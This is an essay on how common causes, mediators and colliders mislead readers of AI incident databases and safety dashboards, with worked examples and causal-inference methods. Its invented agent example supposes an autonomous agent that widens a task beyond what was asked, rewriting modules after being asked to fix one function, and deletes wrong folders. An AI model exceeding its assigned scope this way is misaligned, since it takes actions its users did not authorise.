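# Confounding by Shared Causes in AI Incident Data and Safety Monitoring

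## How a common cause misleads a reader of incident data

AI incident data are records of harms and near-harms in which an AI system played some part. Regulators, journalists, insurers and developers use them to learn which systems are dangerous and whether harms are getting worse. A typical record lists the harm with a few other facts, such as the model, its developer, how it was being used, or the date. Any of these can be a *tracked factor*, meaning a variable that is recorded with the harm and that readers are tempted to blame for it.

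Blaming a tracked factor for a harm is a mistake when some third thing causes both. Statisticians call this third thing a confounder, or *common cause*, and the resulting error confounding. Hospitals are the standard example. The best hospital in a region may have the highest death rate because doctors elsewhere send it their sickest patients. How sick patients are affects both where they go and whether they die, so the hospital looks bad even though its care is good. An AI system can get an undeserved reputation in the same way, and how easily that happens depends on what the incident records contain.

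### What the records contain

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 as a public collection modeled on aviation's accident archives. Members of the public submit reports, mostly press stories, and editors attach each report to an "incident", the database's short account of one event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 962 incidents in March 2025, each with between 1 and 58 reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports by October 2025. The AIID's May 2026 talk, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gives a later count of reports in its title. Because most reports are press stories, counting reports instead of incidents mostly measures press coverage.

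*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' current rules. A candidate needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual harm or a credible near miss, and at least one adequate source. The collection excludes model errors that stay inside testing, routine outages, and general criticism of a product. The editor must also judge that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI. This judgment is in a sense a finding about causes, but it concerns a single event. Editors don't see the crashes a driving system prevents, so a thousand entries about the system could meet this test even if it were safer than the human drivers it replaced.

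The OECD runs the other large public collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which automates much of what AIID's editors do by hand. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly have followed) and unrelated news. About 1,000 AI events a day yield about 10 entries, though the OECD elsewhere gives an average of 30. Because AIM also counts hazards, its total can rise in a month when nobody was harmed. The OECD expects AIM to capture only a subset of incidents and hazards.

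The law, rather than news coverage, determines what a mandatory register includes. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report its collisions, and the state also has figures for the autonomous miles these companies drive. Abraham and colleagues call this a rare benchmark, and it is rare for AI. Most reporting duties for other AI systems are far narrower. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that under the EU's AI Act, reports of "serious incidents" go to separate authorities, which have no mandate to pool or publish them. California's frontier AI law and New York's, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and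 Heim, 2025) also describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers to report illegal content to the government.

Companies know much more than any of these. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says that many collect "incident analogues", which are user complaints, bug reports and flags on model flaws. Staff can follow these signals by model version or mode of use on an internal display called a safety dashboard. McGregor says little of this is made public because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand a written account of harm in court. Outsiders therefore cannot check the analysis, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. The figures that companies do publish are also biased. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, lists investment in detection among the biases of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures,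 since a company that looks harder finds more incidents.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, in which harm is spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case shows it. It also warns that mandatory reporting would not fill every gap, since logs go missing and developers do not always know what their customers built on top of a model. But the largest omission in AIID and AIM is the conversations, trips and diagnoses in which nothing went wrong.

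### One count, three unknowns

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues break a raw incident count into the same three ingredients. (The agreement is less independent than it looks, as the papers share several authors.) Written as an identity, it is:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate per unit of exposure × recording probability

Here, *exposure* means the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or tasks run. It does not mean the suspected cause itself, as it often does in epidemiology. The *recording probability* is the chance that a harm that occurred is recorded in the database.

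Suppose a chatbot holds 1 million conversations in its first year and 4 in every 10,000 do harm. If one in ten of those 400 harms reaches an incident database, readers see 40 reports. In the second year, the chatbot holds 3 million conversations, engineers halve the harm rate to 2 in 10,000, and greater press interest raises the share of harms that reach the database to 15%. There are now 600 harms and 90 reports. Reports have risen by a factor of 2.25 (3 × 1.5 × 0.5), although each conversation is half as likely to do harm. Harms have also risen by half, so a health ministry would have reason to worry even though the engineers' fix worked.

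A reader cannot tell from an incident count alone why it rose, because the count depends on exposure, the harm rate and the recording rate, all of which are unknown. If exposure and the harm rate each rise by half and the recording rate stays the same, the count grows 2.25 times, and the product has become worse. The count grows just as much if the recording rate rises by half instead of the harm rate, although the product is then no worse.

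The identity also simplifies the data by treating each entry as one harm. Mengesha and colleagues found AIID entries that cover hundreds of instances. In AIM, one event can instead produce several entries, because AIM adds articles to an event for four days and the OECD says that later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a hard lower bound on true harm. That is probably right for most purposes, but AIID's editors collect allegations without adjudicating them, so false allegations would make the bound less reliable. The harm rate is also an average over very different uses of a system, which allows confounding.

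### Common cause, mediator and collider

Suppose users of an agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) can choose between an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without asking, and a supervised mode, in which a person approves each step. A manager wants to know whether autonomy causes harm, so the tracked factor is the mode.

Task difficulty may be a common cause of both autonomous mode use and harm. Users turn on autonomous mode for long, hard jobs because approving two hundred steps is tedious, and hard jobs go wrong more often whether or not anyone is watching. Autonomy and harm would then be correlated even if autonomy had no effect on harm. A reader of the data should therefore compare autonomous and supervised tasks of similar difficulty.

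A *mediator* is a variable through which the tracked factor produces its effect. Suppose that autonomy does raise the harm rate, because nobody is there to stop the agent from deleting the wrong folder. Human review is then the mediator, since the mode affects the amount of review, which in turn affects harm. If the manager compares only tasks that had the same amount of review, the comparison removes this effect. The gap between the modes disappears, and the manager wrongly concludes that autonomy is harmless.

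Task difficulty and the amount of review look alike in a spreadsheet because both correlate with the mode and with harm. A reader can't tell them apart from the correlations in the dashboard and needs to know how the work proceeds. A task is hard before anyone picks a mode, and the amount of review then depends on the mode picked.

A *collider* is a variable that two others both influence. Selecting on it creates a link between those two, even where none exists otherwise. Entry into a press-based database is a collider because it depends on both how severe the harm was and how famous the developer is. Atherton and McGregor expect prominent companies and spectacular events to be over-represented in AIID. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with corporate risk disclosures, likewise says incident databases favour large, English-speaking AI companies.

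Suppose a famous developer and an obscure one each cause 1,000 harms, 100 severe and 900 minor. Severe harms always make the news, but minor harms do so only one time in three for the famous developer and one time in nine for the obscure one. A database built from news reports would then hold 400 incidents for the famous developer (100 severe, 300 minor) and 200 for the obscure one (100 severe, 100 minor). Severe cases would make up 25% of the famous developer's incidents and 50% of the obscure one's. A reader would conclude that little-known developers build more dangerous systems, even though the true share of severe harms is 10% for both.

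This distortion would go away if fame increased the reporting of severe and minor harms by the same proportion. That seems unlikely for the press. A death will get coverage whoever made the product, while a chatbot's rude answer is news mainly if people have heard of the chatbot. Splitting the data further doesn't help, since every incident in the database has already been selected this way.

### A missing denominator, biased recording and confounding

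People who criticise incident counts tend to run several complaints together. They are worth separating, because each needs different data to put right.

The *missing denominator* is a lack of exposure figures. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls it the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field. He thinks autonomous vehicles are largely an exception, because regulators can know how many miles they drive, but that nearly every other use of AI has the problem. In hiring, surveys show that almost all large employers use automated screening, but nobody knows how many decisions the software shapes. Medicine is harder still, because it is unclear what to count. A hospital would get different rates from the same adverse outcomes depending on whether it divided them by the number of outputs a model generates, decisions in which a clinician responded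 to one, or patient encounters in which some AI was running.

*Biased recording* distorts the numerator. Even when few harms are recorded, developers can still be compared if the recording probability is the same for all of them. If one in ten harms is recorded for every developer, the ratios between developers are correct. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute levels for a similar reason, since a stable bias largely cancels from one year to the next. But if two developers have identical products and identical use, and the press reports 30% of one's harms and 10% of the other's, the first will appear three times as dangerous.

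Other industries have sometimes measured the recording probability. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. For AI, the evidence is mostly about whether this probability is rising or falling, and it is mixed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that public attention brings more incidents into AIID just as usage grows, which creates a spurious link between usage and recorded incidents, but also that the press loses interest as AI becomes ordinary. It suggests that the loss of interest probably has the larger effect, but does not measure this.

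Because of confounding, an analyst who knows every use and every harm can calculate the rate of harm exactly and still be wrong about what caused the harm. Santoro notes that in medicine, an accurate rate of adverse outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot show that the AI caused them. Showing that requires a comparison with unassisted care. His essay is about denominators and does not develop the point further, but it deserves more attention because a reader who has a good denominator is likely to trust the result too much.

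Complaints about incident data are most often confused with one another when they concern growth in deployment. Abraham and colleagues write that uncorrected counts are "confounded" by deployment, reporting and the underlying harm rate. In the strict sense, however, growth in deployment is a confounder only when the question concerns a tracked factor that changes along with it. Someone who asks only whether chatbots do more harm per conversation than they did last year has a denominator problem and can solve it by counting conversations.

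A new law is the clearest example. Legislators often act because a technology is spreading quickly. If use then doubles in the year after the law takes effect, the incident count doubles too, and the law looks useless or even harmful. But the spread of the technology caused both the law and the extra incidents. If the law also requires companies to report incidents, each incident is more likely to be recorded, which makes the law look even worse. Investment similarly pays both for more capable models and for getting them to more people, so capability scores and incident counts would rise together even if greater capability made no single use more dangerous.

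A model release is harder to interpret because it can itself increase use. If use was already climbing when the release came, the growth is a confounder. But if the new model attracted the new users, the growth is a mediator, and the release did cause the additional harms. Whether to divide incidents by use then depends on what the reader wants to know. A regulator who cares about total harm should use the raw count, while an engineer who wants to know whether the new model is more dangerous per conversation should divide by use.

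### A worked example

The example of the agent with two modes can show confounding without the other faults. In this version, which uses invented figures, the agent runs 10,000 tasks in each of its autonomous and supervised modes, so exposure is known and equal. The dashboard records every harm. Hard tasks cause harm 5% of the time and routine tasks 1% of the time in either mode, but users choose autonomous mode mostly for hard tasks.

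| | Autonomous: tasks | Autonomous: harms | Autonomous: rate | Supervised: tasks | Supervised: harms | Supervised: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Routine tasks | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 420 | 4.2% | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |

The upper rows compare hard tasks with hard tasks and routine tasks with routine tasks, and they show no gap between the modes. A dashboard that displays only the bottom row shows a harm rate of 4.2% for autonomous mode against 1.8% for the other, so autonomous mode appears 2.33 times as dangerous. With 600 harms recorded, that gap is much too large to be chance, and collecting more data of the same kind would only make the manager more confident in a false conclusion.

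The bottom row shows *crude* rates, which don't account for the common cause. An *adjusted* rate does, for example by calculating what each mode's rate would be if both had the same mix of work. If half the tasks were hard and half routine, each mode's rate would be 3%.

The share of hard tasks is 80% in one mode and 20% in the other, and the harm rate is 4 percentage points higher on hard tasks than on routine ones. Multiplying the 60-point difference in share by the 4-point difference in harm gives 2.4 points, which is the whole false gap between 4.2% and 1.8%. If either difference were zero, there would be no false gap. A common cause has to be related to both the tracked factor and the harm to mislead a reader, and a weak relation to either one keeps the false gap small. Someone who objects that "there might be a confounder" therefore ought to name one and say how strong those relations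 would have to be to explain the gap.

The error can also hide or reverse a real effect. Suppose autonomous mode actually cuts harm by a fifth, to 4% on hard tasks and 0.8% on routine ones, perhaps because impatient supervisors approve bad steps. With the same allocation of tasks, its crude harm rate is 3.36%, so it still looks nearly twice as dangerous as supervised mode. Or suppose autonomy doubles the harm rate, to 10% and 2%, and a cautious firm supervises 8,000 hard tasks and 2,000 routine ones, leaving 2,000 hard tasks and 8,000 routine ones to autonomous mode. The crude rate is then 3.6% for autonomous mode and 4.2% for supervised mode. The firm would mistake the more dangerous mode for the safer one because it had cautiously supervised most of the hard tasks.

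*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) considers the same question for real deployments, where more automation may be associated with a higher rate of harm. It acknowledges that a strong enough unmeasured confounder could explain the whole association, and that unreported incidents could also distort it.

Splitting by difficulty works in the example because difficulty is the only common cause and someone labelled the tasks before they ran. Labels that staff add afterwards can mislead. If an engineer marks a task "hard" because it ended in a deleted database, the harm has influenced the label, and the rates within each group are no longer reliable.

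Splitting by difficulty also requires data on the harmless tasks. Suppose a public database listed all 600 harms and the difficulty of each task, but left out the 19,400 tasks that went well. A reader who split the incidents by difficulty would find 400 autonomous and 100 supervised incidents among hard tasks, and 20 autonomous and 80 supervised incidents among routine tasks. Autonomy would seem four times as dangerous as supervision for hard work and four times as safe for routine work. Both findings are false because they compare counts of incidents instead of rates. The split is the right remedy for confounding, but calculating the rates also requires the total number of tasks in each group.

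## How a common cause is identified and tested for

In the agent example, task difficulty explains the whole gap between the two modes because the figures were invented to show this. An analyst with real records has to identify which variables could be common causes, then test whether they explain the association. The tools come mostly from philosophy, epidemiology and economics, and people who study AI incidents have only begun to discuss them.

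### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the basic idea in *The Direction of Time* (1956). He argued that if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. If an earlier event causes both, the correlation should vanish among cases where that event occurred, and also among cases where it did not. Reichenbach said that the common cause then "screens off" each effect from the other.

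Reichenbach's own example was a theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through it with numbers. The leading man and the leading lady each fall seriously ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but both are ill on about 7% because they eat at the same restaurants. On the one night in ten when the food is bad, each has an 80% chance of falling ill, compared with 10% on other nights. Once we know whether the food was bad, learning that he is ill doesn't change the probability that she is. Task difficulty screens off mode from harm in the same way, since hard tasks result in harm 5% of the time in both modes and routine tasks 1%.

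The principle applies to patterns rather than single events. When both actors are ill on the same night, the chance that they ate bad food is about 88%, so on roughly one such night in eight the food was fine. Likewise, an analyst who knows that difficulty explains the correlation between autonomy and harm still can't conclude that difficulty caused a particular folder to be deleted.

The best-known objection to the common cause principle comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. Yet nobody thinks that one causes the other, or that something else causes both. Sober, as quoted in San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, regards each series as rising for reasons of its own. Defenders of the principle reply that the correlation exists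 only in the sample. Each year's sea level is bound to be close to the previous year's, so the years aren't independent draws, and the usual measures of correlation don't reveal any underlying dependence. But illnesses also last for several days, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same reasoning might rule out the theatre troupe example.

Monthly AI incident counts will correlate with almost anything else that has grown since 2020, even though the two may have no common cause. A simple check is to compare month-to-month changes instead of monthly totals. If incidents and the other series did not jump in the same months, the correlation between their totals is weak evidence of a causal link. The check can miss a shared cause that acts slowly, so a lack of matching jumps does not rule out a real connection.

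The principle also assumes that the cases are unselected. Selection on a collider, such as entry into a press-based database, can create a statistical association between two variables that have no common cause.

### Causal graphs and the back-door criterion

An analyst can infer from Reichenbach's principle that a common cause may exist, but not which variables to adjust for. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a rule for choosing those variables using a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In the agent example, one arrow runs from difficulty to mode and another from difficulty to harm. The manager wants to know whether a third runs from mode to harm.

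Two variables can be associated through a path of arrows between them, even if the path runs against an arrow's direction. The path mode ← difficulty → harm associates mode with harm even though mode has no effect on harm. Holding difficulty fixed blocks this path, and holding a mediator fixed blocks the path that runs through it. A path is already blocked if it contains a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to, and holding the collider fixed opens the path.

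Pearl calls a path a "back-door" path if it starts with an arrow pointing into the tracked factor. A set of variables Z meets his *back-door criterion* for a tracked factor X and a harm Y if no variable in Z is an effect of X, and if Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y. An analyst who has such a set can calculate the effect of X from observational data with the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z)

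The sum runs over the values of Z. The expression do(X) refers to what would happen if someone imposed X on every case, instead of letting users choose it. For autonomous mode, with half of all 20,000 tasks hard and half routine, the formula gives:

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.03

Supervised mode has the same two harm rates, so its adjusted rate is also 3%. The adjustment needs some tasks of each kind in each mode. If users had never supervised a hard task, the formula would be missing one of the two rates it averages for supervised mode.

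An analyst can meet the criterion without measuring every common cause. Suppose ambitious users bring harder tasks, and ambition affects the choice of mode and the risk of harm only through task difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty is then enough, even if nobody can measure ambition.

Adjusting for everything that comes before the tracked factor can introduce bias. Suppose that teams keen on automation choose autonomous mode more often and also keep detailed logs. Teams with sensitive data keep detailed logs too, and suffer more harm. Detailed logging is then a collider, a shared effect of keenness on automation and sensitive data, though it resembles a confounder because it comes before the choice of mode and correlates with both mode and harm. Among teams with detailed logs, those that are not keen on automation are more likely to hold sensitive data, because their logging must have some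 other cause. Adjusting for logging by comparing only these teams would therefore make supervised mode look more dangerous than it is.

### Confounder or mediator?

The calculation above assumes that the arrow runs from task difficulty to mode, because users tend to pick autonomous mode for hard tasks. Suppose instead that all tasks start out alike and that an agent working alone tends to widen them. For example, an agent asked to fix one function rewrites the module and then the modules that depend on it, whereas a supervisor would have stopped it after the first change. By the end, 8,000 of the 10,000 autonomous tasks are hard, compared with 2,000 of the supervised ones.

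Every cell in the table of tasks and harms is the same, but difficulty is now a mediator. The crude rates of 4.2% and 1.8% are correct, because autonomous mode causes an extra 240 harms per 10,000 tasks. Adjusting for difficulty gives 3% for both modes and hides the effect.

Before switching autonomous mode off, a manager would want to know which explanation is true. If users choose the mode for hard tasks, switching it off leaves the total at 600, because the same tasks will do the same harm under supervision. If the mode itself makes tasks hard, switching it off cuts the total to 360.

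When one variable screens off two others, more data of the same kind can't show whether it is their common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that three graphs fit such data equally well, because the variable may be a common cause of the other two or a link in a causal chain running in either direction. Its supplement, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, adds that a variable can meet all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. An analyst therefore has to know how the records were produced. If someone rated difficulty from the user's original request, before anyone chose a mode, the mode can't have affected the rating. If the rating comes from the number of files the agent changed, the mode probably did affect it. Where difficulty both influenced the choice of mode and was affected by it, the analyst should adjust for difficulty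 at the start but not for difficulty at the end.

Colliders can help determine the direction of causation, because they produce a pattern that common causes and chains do not. Suppose the software is preset to autonomous mode in some offices and supervised mode in others, purely because of when each office installed it. If difficulty drives the choice of mode, both groups of offices will have the same share of hard tasks. If the mode makes tasks harder, offices preset to autonomous mode will have a larger share. The preset, a fourth variable, can therefore show which way the arrow points, but only if the analyst already knows that it is unrelated to the kind of work an office does. The analyst still needs outside knowledge, although it may be easier to obtain in this case.

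### Stratification and matching

The most direct test for a suspected confounder is stratification, which means splitting the data by that factor, as in the split by task difficulty, and checking whether the association remains. Matching does much the same thing by pairing each autonomous task with a similar supervised one. In the example, only 2,000 hard tasks were supervised and only 2,000 routine ones were autonomous, so one-to-one matching yields 4,000 pairs. Each mode has 120 harms among its 4,000 matched tasks, which is 3% again. The drawback is that 12,000 of the 20,000 tasks go unused.

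Regression models extend the idea to many variables at once but keep its main assumption. *COSMOS-E*, a 2019 guide to reviewing observational studies, says that all such adjustments assume no unmeasured confounding, and that this assumption often fails because researchers did not assess some confounders or measured them imprecisely. It also warns that matching on a mediator, a variable that lies between cause and effect, can add bias.

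Measuring a shared cause imprecisely biases results more than people tend to expect. Suppose the label "hard" covers some tasks with a 3% risk of harm and others with a 7% risk. If three quarters of the hard autonomous tasks are of the riskier kind, but only a quarter of the hard supervised ones, the harm rates among "hard" tasks will be 6% and 4%. Autonomous mode will look 50% more dangerous even after stratification, although it still has no effect. If adjusting for a crude measure shrinks an association without eliminating it, adjusting for a better measure may well eliminate it.

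Public AI incident databases usually contain few of the variables an outside analyst would need to test for a common cause by stratification. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* found that the main databases record information such as the sector and the type of harm, but contain no activity logs, system details or information about which tools an agent used.

### Negative controls

A negative control may reveal a suspected confounder that nobody measured. In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) took the idea from laboratory work, where experimenters repeat a procedure without its key ingredient. If the effect still appears, something else is producing it.

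In observational data, the analyst repeats the comparison with an outcome that the tracked factor can't affect, or with a factor that can't affect the harm. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative controls and how to use them* that the substitute outcome or factor must have no causal link with the other variable in the comparison and must share the sources of bias that the analyst is worried about.

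Suppose users' requests to the agent contain contradictory instructions in 10% of hard tasks and 2% of routine ones. The user writes the request before choosing a mode, so the mode can't have caused the contradictions. But if the manager compares the modes, contradictions will appear in 8.4% of autonomous tasks and 3.6% of supervised ones. This gap suggests that the two modes handle different kinds of work, and the manager can see it without measuring difficulty.

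It is easy to choose a bad control, such as the mode a user picks for the next task. That choice can't cause harm in the present task, but a user whose folder has just vanished may well switch to supervised mode, so the harm affects the control and the first condition fails. The second condition is harder to check. If the real confounder were the user's inexperience, and inexperienced users wrote requests as consistent as anyone's, there would be no gap in contradictions and the confounding would remain hidden.

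A 2023 article, also called *Negative controls*, adds that an association with the control may come from measurement error or selection rather than confounding, and that two opposite biases can cancel out and produce a falsely reassuring null result. For these reasons, a negative control is usually more convincing when it shows an association than when it doesn't, though neither result is conclusive. Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance what they will count as a null result.

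Some methods also use negative controls to correct an estimate. One needs only a single control outcome but assumes that the tracked factor has the same additive effect on everyone. Another uses both a control outcome and a control factor. A third runs the analysis on dozens of controls (37 and 67 in its two original applications) and uses the spread of false associations to estimate how far off the main result could be. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. An AI developer with detailed logs could probably find that many controls, but someone working from press reports probably could not.

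### Comparisons over time

Some common causes are stable features of a person or an organisation, such as skill, patience or line of business. An analyst can remove the confounding from all of these, measured or not, by comparing each person or organisation with itself. Epidemiologists do this when they compare a patient's days on a drug with the same patient's days off it. For the agent, the analyst would compare each user's autonomous tasks with the same user's supervised ones.

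Self-comparison assumes that nothing relevant changes along with the tracked factor. That assumption fails in the agent example because each user saves autonomous mode for the hard jobs, so the false gap appears within every user's own record. Self-comparison can also mislead when a harm prompts the change. If a firm turns off autonomous mode after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better whatever the firm does, and the improvement will look like a result of turning it off.

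*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group to account for changes over time. Suppose a company launches autonomous mode in its northern region, where the harm rate then rises from 2% to 4%. In the southern region, which does not yet have the mode, the rate rises from 1% to 2% over the same period. Subtracting the southern rise from the northern one gives an effect of one percentage point.

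The key assumption is that without the launch, both regions would have followed parallel trends. In the example, both rates doubled, so an analyst who expects trends to be parallel in proportional rather than absolute terms would find no effect. The analyst can't tell from these four numbers which version of the assumption is right, although data from several earlier periods would help. The assumption also fails if the company launched first where use was already changing fastest, or if the launch drew reporters to the north and raised the recording probability only there.

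A staggered rollout, in which regions get the mode at different dates, offers more comparisons, but some of them can hide the mode's effect. Suppose the mode adds one point to the harm rate in its first six months and two points after that, and the north gets it in January and the south in July. In July the southern rate rises by one point because the mode has arrived, and the northern rate also rises by one point because the effect there is growing. An analyst who uses the north as the comparison group finds no difference between the two increases. Standard regression methods can include such comparisons without making it obvious. Comparing each new region only with regions that don't have the mode yet avoids the problem, but this is impossible once every region has it.

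### Instruments and random assignment

The office presets described earlier are an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the tracked factor but has no other connection with the harm. Suppose 70% of tasks run in autonomous mode in offices where it is the preset, and 30% in other offices. If the mode has no effect, both groups of offices should have the same harm rate, however users sort their tasks. If the rates are instead 3.4% and 3.0%, the analyst divides the 0.4-point difference by the 40-point difference in use and finds that autonomous mode adds one percentage point to the risk of harm.

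This estimate covers only the tasks whose mode depended on the preset, so it may not apply to users who would have chosen the same mode anyway. It also assumes that the preset never leads anyone to choose the opposite mode.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the instrument affects harm only through the use of autonomous mode. Data can sometimes refute this assumption but never confirm it. For example, offices preset to autonomous mode may have installed the software later and therefore run a newer model. When the instrument is weak, even a small violation can cause a large error. If the preset raises use by only 5 percentage points and the newer model adds 0.1 points of harm, dividing 0.1 by 0.05 gives a false effect of 2 points.

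Random assignment avoids most of this. If a firm flips a coin to choose the mode for each task, neither difficulty nor any unknown common cause can influence the choice. Both modes start with about the same mix of work, so their crude rates can be compared fairly. The experiment also shows whether difficulty is a common cause or a mediator. If users had been choosing autonomous mode for hard tasks, the randomised rates will both be about 3%. If autonomy makes tasks harder, they will be 4.2% and 1.8%.

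The limits of random assignment are mostly practical. Users may switch out of their assigned mode, and comparing tasks by the mode actually used then brings the confounding back. Analysts should instead compare tasks by assigned mode, which can also serve as an instrument for the mode used. Tasks may interfere with each other if several agents edit the same files. Nobody should randomly assign people to a product that is likely to hurt them. Severe harms are also so rare that a firm would need about 2.4 million tasks in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 harms per 100,000 tasks, at the usual 5% significance level. A large developer might manage that, but a hospital or a regulator could not.

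### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

Often none of these tests is available, and a critic can always say that some unmeasured factor explains the result. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong that factor would have to be. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved a bound that needs only two numbers. One is how much more common the confounder is in one group than in the other, as a ratio. The other is the largest ratio by which the confounder raises the risk of harm within either group. If these are a and b, confounding can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most:

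a × b / (a + b − 1)

In the agent example, hard tasks make up 80% of one mode's work and 20% of the other's, so a is 4. Hard tasks are five times as likely as easy ones to result in harm, so b is 5. The *bounding factor* is 4 × 5 / (4 + 5 − 1) = 2.5. The observed ratio of 2.33 is below this, so difficulty is strong enough to explain the whole gap.

The factor of 2.5 is a worst case, which confounding would reach if all autonomous tasks and a quarter of supervised tasks were hard, keeping a at 4. With the actual shares of 80% and 20%, difficulty inflates the ratio by a factor of 2.33. Someone who knew only the two strengths could conclude that the true ratio is at least 2.33 / 2.5, or 0.93, which is consistent with either no effect or a real increase in risk.

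If nobody can say how strong the confounder is, the calculation can run backwards. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the *E-value*, which is the smallest strength that would explain away a risk ratio RR if a and b were equal:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 2.33, this comes to about 4.1. A confounder weaker than 4.1 on both measures could not produce the gap. If one measure is below 4.1, the other has to be above it. For difficulty, a is 4, so b must be at least 4.2, and it is 5.

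The same formula applies to the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. With 420 harms against 180, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.96 to 2.77, and the E-value for the lower end is 3.3. Collecting more tasks would narrow the interval and move this E-value towards 4.1, the E-value for the ratio itself, but not beyond it, because a larger sample doesn't weaken a confounder.

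Whether an E-value of 4.1 is large depends on the subject. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as babies who were only breastfed. The researchers had adjusted for several social factors but not for the mother's smoking. The E-value is 7.2, and smoking is unlikely to be that strongly associated with both feeding and infant death. Even if smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, the formula-fed babies would still be at least 2.4 times as likely to die of respiratory infection. For the agent, a fourfold difference in the share of hard tasks is plausible because users have an obvious reason to sort tasks that way.

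A confounder of the strength given by the E-value could explain the association but would not necessarily do so, and a rare one would usually have less effect. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) notes that the E-value shows how much confounding a critic has to suppose but does not correct for it. The E-value also refers only to confounding beyond what the study has already adjusted for, so the same value is more impressive after careful adjustment than after none.

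For incident databases, the E-value's biggest drawback is that it covers only confounding. If the press reports 30% of one developer's harms and 10% of an identical rival's, the data show a false ratio of 3. That ratio has an E-value of about 5.4, which looks robust.

### Proposals for AI incident data

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. It distinguishes reconstructing a single incident from analyzing patterns across many. In a 2024 demonstration of single-incident analysis, Simon Mylius used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arranged them in fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. Such work can establish what went wrong in one incident, but not whether a tracked factor raises the rate of harm.

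Analysis across incidents has so far focused on counts. Abraham and colleagues propose a procedure that corrects for reporting delays, use and media attention before looking for a change in the trend. Mengesha and colleagues classify trends in harm and use, and have tried their scheme in case studies. Both deal mainly with the missing denominator and biased recording, not confounding.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* comes closer to the methods in this section. It proposes to estimate how the level of automation affects harm, and lists instrumental variables, difference-in-differences, bounds on the effect of unreported incidents, and the E-value. It also suggests *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. If a bank requires human review of transactions over $10,000, transactions of $9,990 and $10,010 should be similar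 except for the review. The method fails if customers split their payments to stay under the limit.

The paper leaves all of this to future work and applies none of it to real incident data. Its only real case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. Its estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the loss by 83% depends on an assumed probability that a failure would still have led to harm, so the estimate illustrates the framework but does not test it.

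Several of the proposed designs also look doubtful. One candidate instrument is the arrival of cloud machine-learning services in a jurisdiction, but besides increasing automation, this would bring new users and new models, either of which could affect harm directly. The paper proposes using the EU AI Act's oversight tiers as a discontinuity, but the Act sorts systems largely by purpose rather than by a score with a cutoff, and systems in different tiers may differ in many ways. The difference-in-differences design would compare jurisdictions that required human oversight earlier with those that required it later, but the early ones may have acted because harms were already rising there. The bounds widen with the share of incidents that go unreported, and for most AI harms that share is probably large enough to make them uninformative.

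Another problem is that the framework's main equation assumes a system's chance of failing doesn't depend on how automated it is. This is false in the agent example, because the tasks users hand over to autonomous mode are the ones most likely to fail. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may not hold and suggests testing it by comparing pre-deployment error rates across levels of automation.

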